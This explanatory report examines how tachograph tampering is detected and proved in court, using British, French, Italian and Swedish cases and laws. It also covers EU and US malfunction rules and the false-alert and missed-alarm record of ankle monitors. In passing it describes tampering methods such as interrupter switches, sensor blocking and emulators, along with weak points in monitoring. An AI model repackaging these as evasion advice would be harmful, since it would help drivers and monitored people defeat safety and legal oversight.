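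Trans.INFO reports that the interference also affects trucks, but the three governments mention only aircraft and ships. Their figures are a poor guide to conditions on the road, because an aircraft at cruising height can pick up a transmitter hundreds of kilometres away, while hills and the horizon shield a truck. In December 2025, ten member states gave better support for Trans.INFO's claim, reporting in the Council of the European Union's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) jamming and spoofing* (2025) that interference had spread to land transport. They cited Lithuanian data showing that the number of detected sources in Russia's Kaliningrad region rose from 5 in March 2025 to 31 by October.

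A driver who blames a gap on jamming has to show that the vehicle was somewhere interference was likely when the gap began. Jamming near Kaliningrad, for example, does not explain a gap that began outside Milan. Trans.INFO sensibly advises drivers to note the time and place, save the tachograph data and ask a service centre to confirm that the device works. The service centre's report can rule out a broken aerial but not tampering, because the tachograph would also work normally if the driver had used a portable jammer and then put it away.

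#### What an appeal has to explain

Trans.INFO says official documents are often enough to overturn a fine, but it cites no decision in which this happened. A January 2025 ruling by Italy's highest court of appeal, the Corte di Cassazione (2025), suggests that Italian courts expect more. The case concerned a bus driver who had driven from 6:18 to 8:08 without a card in the tachograph. The company said that a technical anomaly had prevented the driver from inserting the card and that the driver had kept a written record instead. Two courts in Lucca rejected this defence.

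Italy's Court of Cassation also rejected the company's case. Foroeuropeo's *Sanzioni veicolo con cronotachigrafo non funzionante* (2025) explains that the company had neither shown that it was free of fault nor explained the supposed anomaly. In the court's view, ordinary diligence means checking the tachograph constantly, and in any case before each trip.

The case did not involve satellites, but an appeal that merely blames "an anomaly" would have the same weakness. A manufacturer's defect notice can supply the specific technical reason such an appeal lacks, if it covers the model, software version and event in question. The company would still have to show that it had checked the device.

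### Can a cheat hide behind a known defect?

A driver who tampers with a tachograph running version 1214 can cite the same notices as an honest driver. The version number is easy to check, but it shows only that the device could have produced a false warning. Simultaneous warnings in many trucks have a similar weakness, since a few drivers may be cheating even if most are innocent. The speed trace is stronger evidence because it concerns the specific event on that truck.

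The risk that publishing a defect will help people hide tampering therefore depends on the test published with it. Stoneridge's letter of September 2024 gives them little help, because someone who blocks the motion sensor and releases it at 80 km/h leaves the jump in speed that inspectors now know to look for. The thresholds in the Italian circular are far more lenient, because its average-speed rule excuses nearly every "hardware sabotage" entry, however long it lasted.

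Even so, a driver who blocks the sensor to turn driving into rest should also cause the tachograph to record a conflict with the satellite data, and neither Stoneridge nor the Italian ministry asked inspectors to ignore that event. The DVSA excused the false message only "in isolation", so an examiner who finds it together with a motion conflict or a broken seal can still pursue the matter.

Manufacturers could instead warn only the inspectors. Honest drivers would then not know to make a printout or save the speed trace before the tachograph overwrites it. They would also depend on every patrol receiving and reading the warning, and the DVSA could not vouch for patrols in other countries.

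A known defect should stop being an excuse once an update is available. The Joint Research Centre lists software versions 1214 and 1619 as having security vulnerabilities, and since 1 September 2026 they have had to be replaced no later than the truck's next periodic inspection. Inspections take place every two years, so some trucks may run the old software until 2028. A similar requirement has applied to one version of Continental's DTCO 4.1 since 15 July 2026.

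The Joint Research Centre does not describe the vulnerabilities or connect them with the false warnings. Still, an inspector who finds version 1214 on a printout has reason both to doubt the tachograph's warning and to examine the device more closely.

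## How is tachograph manipulation proved, and what must a driver do when the device breaks?

A tachograph record that contradicts the truck's actual journey shows that something went wrong. To prove manipulation, inspectors usually also look for a physical cause, such as a cut cable or a hidden switch, and a court may then ask who knew about it. The law can often be enforced without proving who knew, because drivers and hauliers must record by hand and arrange repairs when a tachograph stops working for any reason.

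### A moving truck with a stationary record

The Upper Tribunal's *Nicholas (t/a Wigan Container Services) v The Secretary Of State For Transport* (2015) describes one investigation almost step by step. The Upper Tribunal hears appeals from Britain's traffic commissioners, who grant and revoke hauliers' licences. Shortly before noon on 26 January 2012, police in the Port of Liverpool stopped a truck pulling a container towards the exit gate. It had an older, analogue tachograph, which records on a paper chart. The chart showed no movement since 4:31 that morning. It also had the driver's daughter's name on it, and the driver was disqualified from driving.

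A dead sensor or a broken cable could have produced the same flat trace. The police called in a vehicle examiner, who suspected a device that suppressed the signal from the gearbox but found no evidence of a magnet there. He then removed the speedometer housing and found an unauthorised wire leading to an ordinary Scania rocker switch on the dashboard, which controlled the speed limiter.

That still did not explain the tachograph. The examiner told the driver, by then under arrest, that he had found the limiter switch, and asked where the tachograph switch was. The driver pointed to one beside the cigarette lighter. Its wires ran to the tachograph's armoured cable below the fuse box, where somebody had cut the cable and exposed the wires inside. Flicking the switch disabled the gearbox signal, so the tachograph behaved as if the truck were parked.

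The absence of a magnet ruled out only one method of manipulation. The wiring was much stronger evidence of tampering, because wear can break a cable but cannot connect it to a switch within the driver's reach.

The switch did not show which journeys it had been used on. To find out, the examiner compared the charts with times recorded independently by the port. He found 31 offences on 74 of the driver's charts and 19 on 32 of the daughter's. Of these 50 offences, 35 were for knowingly making a false record. Some charts carried the name of a man who said he had never driven the truck and had been at physiotherapy on those dates after knee surgery.

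The haulier was the driver's son, and he had a second truck. When the examiner inspected it the next day, its armoured cable had a cut in exactly the same place, repaired with insulating tape. The son said that a thief had taken that truck's charts from his car overnight. The traffic commissioner did not believe him. The first truck's records were enough to prove what its cut was for, but without the second truck's charts nobody could establish whether that truck had ever run with a switch.

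### Looking for the missing kilometres

With a digital tachograph, the inspector starts by downloading the data from the vehicle unit and the driver's card. An event or a gap may point to a particular journey, as may the remote reading that led to the stop. But as earlier cases of false warnings show, the entry alone is a poor basis for a penalty. A simple further check is to compare distances:

missing distance = odometer at the end − odometer at the start − distance recorded by the tachograph

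In August 2026, French gendarmes in Saint-Jean-d'Angély found that a lorry's tachograph had failed to record 333 km, more than half the journey. At 80 km/h, that is over four hours of driving. Trans.INFO's *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301* reports that the driver eventually handed over a remote control and admitted using it to hide driving time.

EU technical rules allow a tachograph in use to misstate distance by up to 4%, or about 25 km on a 634 km journey, so normal measurement error cannot explain the French figures. A sensor that failed halfway could explain them, which makes the remote control and the admission important evidence of tampering. Trans.INFO does not report how the gendarmes established the true distance. The gendarmes demanded a deposit of 3,750 euros, which also covered a missing transport licence. French law allows up to a year in prison and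 a fine of 30,000 euros for such tampering.

Hauliers can run the same check. On paper charts, drivers write the odometer readings in the centre, while the tachograph draws a trace of the distance. In the Liverpool case the readings looked fine at a glance because each day's final figure matched the next day's first. Subtracting each day's first reading from its last and comparing the result with the trace would have exposed the unrecorded driving. The Upper Tribunal concluded that the son should have found the problem this way and could not excuse himself by claiming he didn't know about the switch.

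The odometer helps prove manipulation only if it keeps counting while the tachograph does not. In some trucks the odometer takes its reading from the tachograph, so suppressing the signal stops both. Inspectors then need other evidence, such as toll records, fuel receipts or loading times.

The truck's engine, brake and gearbox computers can also help prove manipulation, because they store fault codes, often with the distance or running time and sometimes with a clock time. If the brake computer logged a fault at 90 km/h while the tachograph was recording rest, the truck was moving. The inspector has to know where each computer gets its speed. Anti-lock brakes have their own wheel sensors, but a computer that gets its speed from the tachograph will repeat the tachograph's error. The clocks may also differ by several minutes.

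The timing of gaps in the record can also suggest their cause. A few gaps near the end of a driver's legal hours are weak evidence of tampering, since long days also give a loose connector more time to fail. Dozens of gaps that each end just as a new working day begins are harder to explain by chance.

### From the roadside to the workshop

Roadside inspectors often cannot establish whether a tachograph has been manipulated. Regeringen's *Kraftfullare åtgärder mot manipulation och allvarligt missbruk av färdskrivare* (2026), the draft law that Sweden's government sent for legal review, explains that finding hidden equipment or altered tachograph software can require a closer examination. A driver may also carry the equipment's remote control in a pocket, where an inspection of the truck will not find it.

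Article 38 of the EU's tachograph regulation allows inspectors to send a truck to an authorised workshop if they have enough evidence to reasonably suspect fraud. The workshop tests whether the tachograph works, records and stores data correctly, and has the right calibration settings. Inspectors can also ask for specific tests for manipulation devices.

The workshop will examine the seals too, including the one that joins the motion sensor to the gearbox. Intact seals do not rule out manipulation, because somebody may have altered the software or used an external magnet. Under EU law, a missing or broken seal must be replaced within seven days.

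If the workshop finds a manipulation device, Article 38 lets the authorities remove it, together with the vehicle unit, other components and the driver's card, and use them as evidence under national rules. Keeping the parts together matters because an expert can show what a small circuit board did only by connecting it to the tachograph it came from. The defence can ask its own expert to repeat the test.

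A workshop test can also clear the driver. If the workshop finds a corroded connector and no foreign parts, and the gaps in the record match the times when the connection failed, a fault is the better explanation. A clean test is weaker evidence when the driver had time to remove something first. In the Liverpool case, an inspection of the second truck in April 2012 found intact seals and no offences on 52 charts, but a tachograph centre had already replaced the cut cable.

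### What British tribunals require

In Britain, an interrupter switch can lead both to criminal proceedings and to a traffic commissioner deciding whether the haulier should keep its licence. The criminal court applies the stricter standard of proof, and for the offence of knowingly making a false record, the prosecution must also prove that the defendant knew the record was false. The commissioner applies the lower, civil standard, but the burden still starts with the authorities because the commissioner must be satisfied that there are grounds for revoking the licence.

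The Liverpool family faced both criminal and regulatory proceedings. The father received a suspended prison sentence of eight months for making false records and altering a seal with intent to deceive. The daughter at first denied knowing about the switch, but later pleaded guilty to conspiring with him to make false entries and received a suspended sentence of five months. The son was not prosecuted over the switch, but the commissioner found that he either knew about the abuse or turned a blind eye to it, and in any event should have known. He lost his licence and was disqualified for five years. The Upper Tribunal upheld the loss of his licence but cut the disqualification to three years.

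#### Does having a device prove dishonesty?

The fullest British discussion of this question, the Upper Tribunal's *Midland Container Logistics Limited & James Donlon* (2020), concerns AdBlue emulators rather than tachographs. Modern diesel trucks inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to reduce nitrogen oxides, and the engine loses power if the system fails or the tank runs dry. An emulator sends the truck's computer false data showing that the system is working normally. The case dealt with two hauliers whose trucks had emulators.

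The hauliers argued that the DVSA had to prove why somebody had fitted an emulator. They said an operator might only have wanted to stop an unrelated engine fault from cutting the power, and that requiring the operator to prove an innocent purpose would reverse the burden of proof.

The Upper Tribunal rejected this. Once the DVSA shows that a working emulator was on the truck, there is an "overwhelming presumption" that its purpose was to defeat the emissions system. The operator then has to persuade the commissioner otherwise, because only the operator is likely to know why the device was fitted. The tribunal did not consider this a real reversal of the burden of proof, and said it would be acceptable even if it were.

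A presumption about purpose still leaves open whether the operator knew of the device. One of the two companies denied this. For that question, the tribunal adopted five categories from earlier cases on impounded vehicles:

1. The person actually knew.
2. The person would have known but for deliberately ignoring the obvious.
3. The person would have known but for wilfully and recklessly failing to ask what an honest and reasonable person would ask.
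4. The person knew of circumstances that would have revealed the facts to an honest and reasonable person.
5. The person knew of circumstances that would have led such a person to make enquiries.

The first three can support a finding of dishonesty. The last two usually amount to no more than negligence, so a commissioner needs separate evidence of a dishonest motive. A haulier who buys a used truck with a device hidden behind the dashboard might fall into none of the five. A haulier who notices that a driver regularly covers 600 km when the chart shows 300, and decides not to ask why, probably falls into the third.

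An emulator that no longer works is weaker evidence of manipulation. The tribunal observed that fitting a non-working emulator is not unlawful, although it raises the question of why it was there and why nobody had removed it.

The traffic commissioners had compared emulators to magnets on tachographs, describing both as potentially lethal fraud. The Upper Tribunal agreed that both create a misleading impression and increase the risk of harm, but found a strict comparison unfair because an exhausted driver is an immediate danger. It did not rule on how tachograph offences are proved. Still, its reasoning about purpose seems to apply at least as well to a switch wired into a tachograph cable, because it is hard to imagine an innocent use for one. The reasoning applies less readily to a loose magnet in a toolbox, since magnets have many ordinary uses.

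Both hauliers won their appeals on procedural grounds, and their cases went back for new hearings. In one, the commissioner had accepted that the company acted "in ignorance rather than deliberate deceit" but later wrote of "three serious acts of deception". In the other, the commissioner told the haulier that his evidence "did not stack up", which the tribunal considered too vague to warn him that he might be found dishonest. Operators must have a chance to answer an allegation of dishonesty before anyone rules on it.

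### Why Sweden changed its law

Sweden's government acknowledged in 2026 that the authorities prosecuted few people for manipulating tachographs and thought the real number of offences was probably far higher. It gave no figures for either, but its account of how the system worked makes the low number of prosecutions plausible.

The Swedish Transport Agency checks companies mainly by requesting their tachograph files. These reviews rarely uncover manipulation, according to *Åtgärder mot manipulation och missbruk av färdskrivare*, a June 2026 report by the Swedish parliament's transport committee (Trafikutskottet). A manipulated device can record a false rest period that looks plausible in the file, so detection depends on roadside checks. Police carry out about 20,000 of these a year, and around 360 officers and civilian vehicle inspectors are trained for the work.

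Police and inspectors who found something suspicious had limited powers to search for evidence. Swedish law generally allows searches of people and vehicles only when the suspected offence can lead to prison, and the specific offence of manipulation was punishable only by a fine. Police could sometimes search on suspicion of a more serious offence, such as forgery or unlawful access to data. The civilian inspectors, who often understood the equipment best, had no power of their own to search a truck for a manipulation device.

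Sweden's *Lag om åtgärder mot manipulation och missbruk av färdskrivare* (Svensk författningssamling 2026:1274) has applied since 1 August 2026. The act punishes falsifying, blocking or deleting tachograph data, and using a vehicle fitted with equipment that can do so, with a fine or up to one year in prison. The same penalty applies to anyone who makes, sells or possesses a product designed or intended for manipulation.

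Under the possession offence, a prosecutor who has the remote control no longer needs to show which journey it falsified. But Swedish criminal law normally requires intent, so a driver who did not know about a device in a borrowed truck should still have a defence.

The Act also provides for two kinds of search:

| | Suspected use of another person's card | Suspected manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains the power | Police officers | Civilian vehicle inspectors |
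| What they may search | The vehicle and the driver | The vehicle |
| What they may look for | The card | Objects that may have served to manipulate the tachograph |
| Extra condition | The search is likely to find the card | Waiting would put the evidence at risk |

Both require reasonable grounds for suspicion. The government gave examples of what might count as grounds to search for a card. Irregular card use shortly before the stop, or repeatedly over the preceding weeks, suggests that the driver still has the second card, but one irregular day long ago does not. Whoever carries out a search must write a record of it and report it at once to a police investigator, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation.

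#### The objections

The first version of the proposal had a lower threshold, requiring only some reason to assume an offence. Per Lennerbrant, one of the Parliamentary Ombudsmen who supervise Sweden's public authorities, objected in *Yttrande över promemorian Kraftfullare åtgärder mot manipulation och allvarligt missbruk av färdskrivare* (2025) that Swedish procedure normally demands reasonable suspicion. He found no convincing argument for treating tachographs differently, and thought the need for the law itself required more analysis. The government raised the threshold in its next draft.

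The Council on Legislation (Lagrådet), a body of senior judges that reviews bills, still advised against the proposed searches for misused cards. In *Kraftfullare åtgärder mot manipulation och allvarligt missbruk av färdskrivare* (2026), the judges pointed out that the government had given no details of how common manipulation and misuse were, or whether they were increasing, so they could not weigh the public interest against the constitutional protection from searches. They also objected that drivers who misused a card faced only a fixed fine under the tachograph rules, and that civilian inspectors lacked police training in the use of coercive powers.

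Parliament kept these searches but limited them to police officers looking for a card that does not belong to the driver. This largely answers the concern about civilian inspectors, whose new power covers only manipulation. The change does not supply the missing figures, and four months after the Act took effect, it is too early to tell whether it has led to more convictions.

### When the tachograph really breaks

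When a tachograph breaks, Article 37 of the EU regulation requires the driver to write down by hand the periods of driving, work and rest that the device is not recording correctly, along with their name, card or licence number, and signature. These notes can go on a chart or on a temporary sheet kept with the driver's card.

The haulier must have an approved fitter or workshop repair the tachograph "as soon as circumstances permit". If the truck cannot return to base within a week of the breakdown or its discovery, the repair must be done on the way. The week is not a general permission to drive with a broken device, so a haulier whose truck returns to its depot on the second day has little excuse for sending it out again unrepaired.

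A driver whose card is lost, stolen or damaged can normally continue without it for up to 15 days, or longer if returning the truck to base takes longer. The driver must make printouts at the start and end of each journey and add the missing details by hand.

In Britain, a person charged over a tachograph that is not in working order has a defence under section 97 of the Transport Act 1968. They must prove that a repair had not yet become reasonably practicable and that the driver was keeping the required manual record. A workshop booking and signed sheets would be good evidence, and an honest driver or haulier should have both.

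#### The American eight-day rule

American truck drivers use electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record driving time automatically. Section 395.34 of the federal motor carrier rules, issued in December 2015, gives a driver 24 hours to notify the employer of a malfunction in writing. The driver must also reconstruct the log for the current day and the previous seven, unless the driver already has those records or the device can still supply them. After that, the driver keeps a paper log until the device works again and shows that log to any inspector who asks.

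The employer has eight days to repair or replace the device after discovering the malfunction or receiving the driver's notice, whichever comes first. An employer that needs longer must ask the federal regulator for an extension within five days of the driver's notice.

The device identifies the malfunction with a letter:

| Code | Type | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Power | Loss of power hides at least 30 minutes of driving in 24 hours |
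| E | Engine connection | The link to required engine data fails for more than 30 minutes in 24 hours |
| T | Timing | The clock is more than 10 minutes out |
| L | Position | The device lacks a valid recent position for more than 60 minutes in 24 hours |
| R | Recording | The device can no longer store or retrieve records properly |
| S | Transfer | Repeated checks of the data transfer function fail |
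| O | Other | The device detects some other malfunction |

Unlike the EU's events and faults, these codes do not separate fraud from breakdown. A driver who unplugs the device and a driver whose plug works loose can both get code E, and both then have the same duties. An EU tachograph records a power interruption after a fifth of a second, while the American power code requires half an hour of missing driving time. The American approach should record fewer trivial malfunctions, but it leaves more room for short manipulations. Smaller inconsistencies lead to a "data diagnostic event", for which the driver follows instructions from the employer and the manufacturer.

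### When saying nothing is the offence

Suppose an inspector finds a tachograph that stopped recording three days ago. The driver blames a bad cable, and nobody can prove otherwise. The inspector can still establish a breach of Article 37 if the driver has no handwritten record and the haulier has arranged no repair. The cause of the failure doesn't matter here, because the driver had to make the record whether the device broke or was tampered with.

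In the Liverpool case, the examiner checked 89 more charts in 2014 and alleged 43 offences, this time over several irregularities in the son's own driving records. Prosecutors considered charging him with making false records but concluded that they could not prove he had done so knowingly, so they charged him instead with five counts of failing, without reasonable excuse, to make a record. He was convicted on all five and fined 850 pounds in total, plus 1,300 pounds in costs.

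On appeal, the son stressed that he had pleaded guilty to missing entries and strongly denied falsifying anything. The distinction is fair, because an offence that doesn't require proof of intent is easier to prove, but a conviction for it establishes less about the person and should carry a lighter punishment. He was fined, while his father and sister received suspended prison sentences for deliberate falsification.

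Sweden charges companies administrative fees for failing to repair a tachograph in time, and the government explains that such fees often require neither intent nor negligence. They suit breaches that an inspector can establish at the roadside, where it is clear who is responsible. The government kept the criminal penalty for manipulation, partly because investigators may need to seize equipment or detain suspects, and partly because it considers a fee too mild for deliberate cheating.

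The Swedish government's 2025 memorandum of the same title lists a fee of 4,000 kronor for a tachograph that does not work correctly and 20,000 for driving on another person's card. If the lower fee were the only risk, a cheat could treat it as a business cost and blame every gap in the record on a fault. Repeated reports of faults therefore need a workshop examination.

A reported fault may still be fake. A driver could flip a switch, write "tachograph broken" on a sheet and invent a rest period. This is risky because the driver commits to a written account before knowing what evidence the inspector has, and port logs or toll records may contradict it. The device must also be repaired, so a mechanic will soon look at it.

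The duty to respond to a malfunction is hardest on drivers who don't notice it. The tachograph's warnings reduce this problem, and the log can show when a warning appeared. If the device gave no warning and the record looked normal, the driver had less reason to act. A rule that excuses a "reasonable" failure to act allows for this, but a fee charged regardless of fault may not.

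## What do ankle monitor alerts detect, and how often are they wrong?

An ankle monitor can detect a broken strap circuit, an open case, a missing radio signal or a position outside the permitted area. The monitor can also report any of these while the wearer is at home obeying the rules. Some American programmes have dismissed most of their alerts as false or trivial, but they seldom define "false". They also count flat batteries and lost signals together with suspected tampering. Officers have also missed real warnings, sometimes because they had more alerts than they could check.

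### How a tag senses interference

An electrical strap carries a small current from the tag through a wire that runs around the leg and back. An optical strap sends light through a fibre from a source at one end to a detector at the other. A cracked fibre or a corroded contact may interrupt the signal only when the wearer moves, causing intermittent alerts much like those caused by someone tampering with the strap.

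An ankle monitor's strap does little to stop a determined wearer, so monitoring depends on the alert and how people respond to it. Caruso and Riccardi explain in *Some ankle bracelet alarms go unchecked*, a 2013 investigation for the Associated Press, that manufacturers make most monitors easy to cut off, partly because the monitors could interfere with medical equipment. The National Institute of Justice standard requires that a tester be able to cut the strap within a minute.

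A tag can use a switch or a light sensor inside its case to detect someone opening it. A hard knock may set off the same alert by cracking the case or jolting the switch. A proximity sensor checks whether the tag is close to the leg, so it can respond if the wearer slips the tag off without breaking the strap, but also if staff fitted the strap too loosely. BI Incorporated's *The Value of Proximity Sensors in Location Tracking*, a manufacturer's page, presents strap, case and proximity sensors as complementary safeguards. An alert is stronger evidence of tampering when these sensors agree, but they are not independent, because one knock or leak could disrupt all three.

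A curfew tag's home unit can lose the tag's radio signal while the wearer is indoors. Thick walls, metal furniture or the wearer's own body can weaken the signal, and a flat battery stops it. Staff also have to set the unit's range long enough that it doesn't record an absence when the wearer is in a far bedroom, but short enough that it detects a visit to the neighbours.

A location tag calculates its position from the travel times of signals from at least four satellites. Buildings can block or reflect these signals. A reflected signal travels further, which shifts the calculated position and can put a wearer who is at home in the street. Where satellite reception is poor, some tags use Wi-Fi or mobile phone masts, which usually give a rougher position.

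The mobile network also carries the tag's data to the monitoring centre. A tag that loses only this connection can keep recording positions and send them later. The American standard requires it to store up to ten days of unsent data and keep that data even if the battery runs flat. If a wearer's location is missing on Saturday, data received by Monday may therefore show that they were at home the whole time.

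### What sets off an alert in Massachusetts

Massachusetts has sorted its ankle monitor alerts into three tiers. Some wearers there have a one-piece tag, and others have a bracelet plus a handheld tracker that they must carry. The table lists some of the alerts.

| Alert | Tier | What triggers it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strap | 1 | Someone has removed or compromised the strap | New installation or change of equipment |
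| Tamper | 1 | Something has compromised the device "in some form" | Hard knock |
| Bracelet gone | 1 | The bracelet is out of range of the tracker | Flat bracelet battery |
| Battery | 2 | The charge is getting low | Ageing battery |
| Unable to connect | 2 | The tag misses its hourly call and a 90-minute grace period | No mobile coverage |
| Motion, no GPS | 3 | The tag moves for 20 minutes in an hour without a satellite signal | Work in a large building |
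| Beacon power disconnected | 3 | The home unit loses mains power | Power cut |

The state names the innocent causes of the "strap" and "bracelet gone" alerts, while the causes given for the other alerts are examples. The first two alerts are in the top tier, so an officer can receive one of the most serious messages because a colleague has just fitted a tag.

The "motion, no GPS" alert removes some of the ambiguity of a lost satellite signal by also requiring a motion sensor to detect movement. A tag lying still in a basement bedroom doesn't trigger it, but a wearer who spends the day walking around a warehouse still does.

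The grace period for a missed call filters out short gaps in coverage. It also allows up to two and a half hours between a tag's last contact and the alert, which gives someone who has disabled the tag a long time to get away.

### What the American standard tests

The National Institute of Justice convened a committee in 2009 to develop the standard and published it in July 2016. The standard's tests focus much more on whether a tag detects interference than on whether it gives false alerts.

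To test the strap sensor, a laboratory closes the tag around the arm of a paper guillotine and cuts the strap. The tag must log the cut within five seconds, and a report must reach the data centre within three minutes after that. The laboratory does this with five new straps, and all five must pass. Because five is a small sample, a model that missed one cut in eight would still pass about half the time ((7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.51).

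A machine then pulls on the strap with a force of 245 newtons, about the weight of 25 kilograms, for five minutes. The strap must stay attached, and the tag's circumference may grow by at most 5%, or 10% if the strap has no fixed steps. The laboratory then pulls harder until the strap gives way or stretches past the limit, which must set off an alert. The laboratory must also record whether the tag raised an alert earlier. Such an alert would be false, but it does not affect whether the tag passes.

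The standard requires a tag's reported position to be within 10 metres of its true position 90% of the time outdoors, and within 30 metres 90% of the time in a building that resembles a house. A tag that records its position every minute takes 1,440 readings a day, so it could be wrong by more than 30 metres 144 times a day while the wearer stays at home and still meet the indoor requirement. These errors would not necessarily cause 144 alerts, because they tend to come in runs and a system can wait for several bad positions before it reacts. Even so, a single position across the road is weak evidence that the wearer left home.

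In another test, the laboratory blocks both the satellite and the mobile signal for about 90 minutes. The system must produce one alert for the lost location and another for the lost communication. It is therefore designed to produce some alerts without any tampering, such as when the wearer loses both signals in a cellar.

Only the optional requirements test whether a tag gives the wrong reason for a lost signal. A supplier can choose to claim that its tag detects metal shielding, mobile jamming or satellite jamming. To test a jamming claim, the laboratory jams the signal in one run and disconnects the aerial that supplies it in the next. To pass, the tag must report jamming in the first run and an ordinary loss of signal in the second.

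The standard sets no limit on the false alarm rate and includes no test in which someone opens the case. Its durability tests check whether tags still collect and transmit positions after exposure to heat, water, shocks and vibration. Measuring false alarms would require a trial in which people wear tags for weeks, because clips loosen and straps wear out in use. The trial would also have to be large. If 100 wearers who never tampered went a month without a false tamper alert, the true rate could still be as high as about three alerts per 100 wearers a month, at 95% confidence.

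### What counts as a false alert?

People call an alert false for different reasons. The measurement may have been wrong, as when the tag recorded a wearer in the street who was asleep at home. The tag may have correctly detected an open strap, but a technician had unclipped it. Or the wearer may really have been out after curfew, but only because the bus was late. A programme that counts all three as false will report a much higher share of false alerts than one that counts only wrong measurements.

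Such figures can differ widely, as they do in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county's *Electronic Monitoring Review* (2022), which consultants wrote for it, describes the largest tagging caseload of any American county or city. The sheriff and the chief judge ran separate programmes, mostly for people awaiting trial.

According to *False alarms*, by Chapman and Frazier, University of Chicago researchers who supplied the sheriff with software and analysis described more than 80% of the alerts from the sheriff's tags as "false positive". The two journalists took the figure from presentation slides that a non-profit had obtained through a records request. Their article doesn't give the researchers' definition of a false positive or the period they studied. *Not an alternative*, a report by the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, dates the finding to 2021. Without a definition,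 we can't tell from the figure how often the tags were wrong, only that staff had to dismiss a great many alerts by hand.

The sheriff's office gave NBC Chicago a quite different account of its alerts. Of 850 alerts, it said it usually considered about 600 genuine, and about ten turned out to be violations that could send someone back to jail. By this count, fewer than 30% were false. But NBC Chicago also watched an investigator follow up an alert for an unauthorised departure. The tag had correctly detected that the man had left, but there was nothing to punish because he had only left a few minutes early for an approved trip to court.

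Both figures could describe the same programme if the sheriff's office counted that alert as genuine and the university researchers would have counted it as a false positive. The figures may also come from different stages, since a call centre reviewed alerts before investigators went out. Either way, only about one alert in 85 led to a violation.

#### What wearers experienced

Shannon Ross told Chapman and Frazier that his tag sent false alarms every day and that officers came to his home more than 20 times in a year and a half. He filmed himself in his room whenever an alarm went off, as one officer had advised. The public defender's office said that at least three tags sounded while their wearers stood before a judge.

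In May 2022, officers handcuffed Charles Bobock five times in eight days over alerts that he had left his home, a converted garage. He then moved in with a neighbour, and in the first week or so the alerts almost stopped, although by his account he moved around the neighbourhood more freely than before. His reasons to cheat had not changed, so the garage probably caused the earlier alerts. The sheriff's office itself blamed "environmental interference" there.

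A home beacon can help in such buildings, because the tag then only has to stay near the beacon. The sheriff had supplied beacons to 178 people, about 13% of whom had more than one. Jeremey Johnson had two but kept receiving accusations, and he said that officers had installed one of them incorrectly.

These stories don't show how common false alerts were, because the journalists looked for people who had trouble with their tags. Better data would have been hard to get. The company running the call centre said it could not separate calls to the sheriff's wearers from calls to people elsewhere. In the chief judge's programme, Cook County found that staff checked each alert by hand but could count confirmed violations only by reading every case file. The programme gave the consultants no alert data.

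False alerts also reached victims. In domestic violence cases, the system can warn a victim by phone when the accused comes near. Victims' advocates told the consultants there were so many false alarms and unnecessary alerts that the benefits did not outweigh the problems.

#### Los Angeles and Massachusetts

In November 2013, Los Angeles County's probation department told its supplier, Sentinel Offender Services, that one in four ankle monitors was faulty because it produced too many false alarms or had a defective battery. Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms* reports that Sentinel blamed badly trained officers and wearers who charged the monitors incorrectly. The figure comes from one side of a contract dispute, and it measures the share of faulty devices, not the number of alerts they caused. Sentinel later replaced the monitors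 with newer models, which suggests that the equipment was at least part of the problem.

The county had also created many alerts itself by marking about 4,900 prohibited areas, roughly one per square mile. A probation officer complained that a single metro ride past schools would set off ten alerts. Because these alerts were accurate, fewer or smaller zones would have prevented them, but better sensors would not have.

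Massachusetts recorded 612,492 alerts from about 2,800 wearers in the year to October 2015, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation excerpted by Longreads. Almost 40% came from tags that could not connect to the network or find a satellite signal. About 1% led to an arrest warrant. Tom Pasquarello, who had run the state's programme, estimated that half of these warrants, around 3,000, may have relied on faulty or incomplete data, but this was an informed guess made without a case-by-case review. The other 99% of alerts were not necessarily false, because many real breaches are too minor for a warrant.

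Other programmes have published only alert counts. Caruso and Riccardi asked a sample of American agencies for their figures, and the 21 that replied had logged 256,408 alarms from 26,343 people in April 2013. Tennessee's auditors examined 68 wearers, whose tags had produced 11,347 alerts in ten months. The Prison Policy Initiative reports that tags on 864 people in Wisconsin lost their satellite signal about 57,000 times in May 2017. The group calls these false alarms, although the tags presumably did lose the signal.

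| Programme | What the figure counts | Per wearer per week |
|---|---|---|
| 21 US agencies, April 2013 | All alarms | 2.3 |
| Tennessee, ten months | All alerts | 3.8 |
| Massachusetts, year to October 2015 | All alerts | 4.2 |
| Wisconsin, May 2017 | Lost satellite signals | 14.9 |

These figures are old, and newer tags may do better. The differences between them reflect settings as much as equipment, because an agency that waits ten minutes before reporting a lost signal will log fewer alerts than one that waits two. More importantly, none of the figures from Cook County, Los Angeles or Massachusetts shows the share of tamper alerts that were false. That share could be much lower than the share for all alerts, since a strap circuit does not depend on satellite reception, but it could still be high if few wearers tamper.

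### Real warnings that officers missed

Programmes that receive too many alerts usually filter them, which can hide important ones. In Syracuse, New York, federal probation officers wary of alarms from causes such as lost satellite signals asked the monitoring company to contact them only if an alert lasted more than five minutes. The rule made sense for brief signal losses, but it also applied to strap alerts. The officers then missed 46 alerts in nine weeks from the tag of David Renz, who was awaiting trial. One came when he removed the tag in March 2013, before committing a rape and a murder.

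Officials in Orange County, Florida, stopped all immediate notifications except those about attempts to remove a tag. Under this policy, a defendant broke his curfew 53 times in a month without any response. Prosecutors say that during one of those violations he shot three people, killing a man who was due to testify against him.

In Colorado, a parole officer received a tamper alert but took five days to check on the man wearing the monitor. Authorities say he had killed two people, including the head of the state's prison system, by the time officers obtained a warrant. Colorado's 212 parole officers were handling about 15,000 alerts a month. The state later required them to respond to tamper alerts within two hours.

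The Tennessee audit suggests that unanswered alerts were routine in some places. Officers had failed to clear or confirm 80% of the 11,347 alerts, including thousands indicating that someone had left home without permission or entered a forbidden place. Since nobody had checked these alerts, the number of false ones is unknown.

### Cook County after the train attack

Cook County later had the same problem. The sheriff stopped accepting new wearers on 1 April 2025, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Adult Probation Electronic Monitoring Program*. The chief judge's office took them on instead, but its pretrial officers cannot make arrests.

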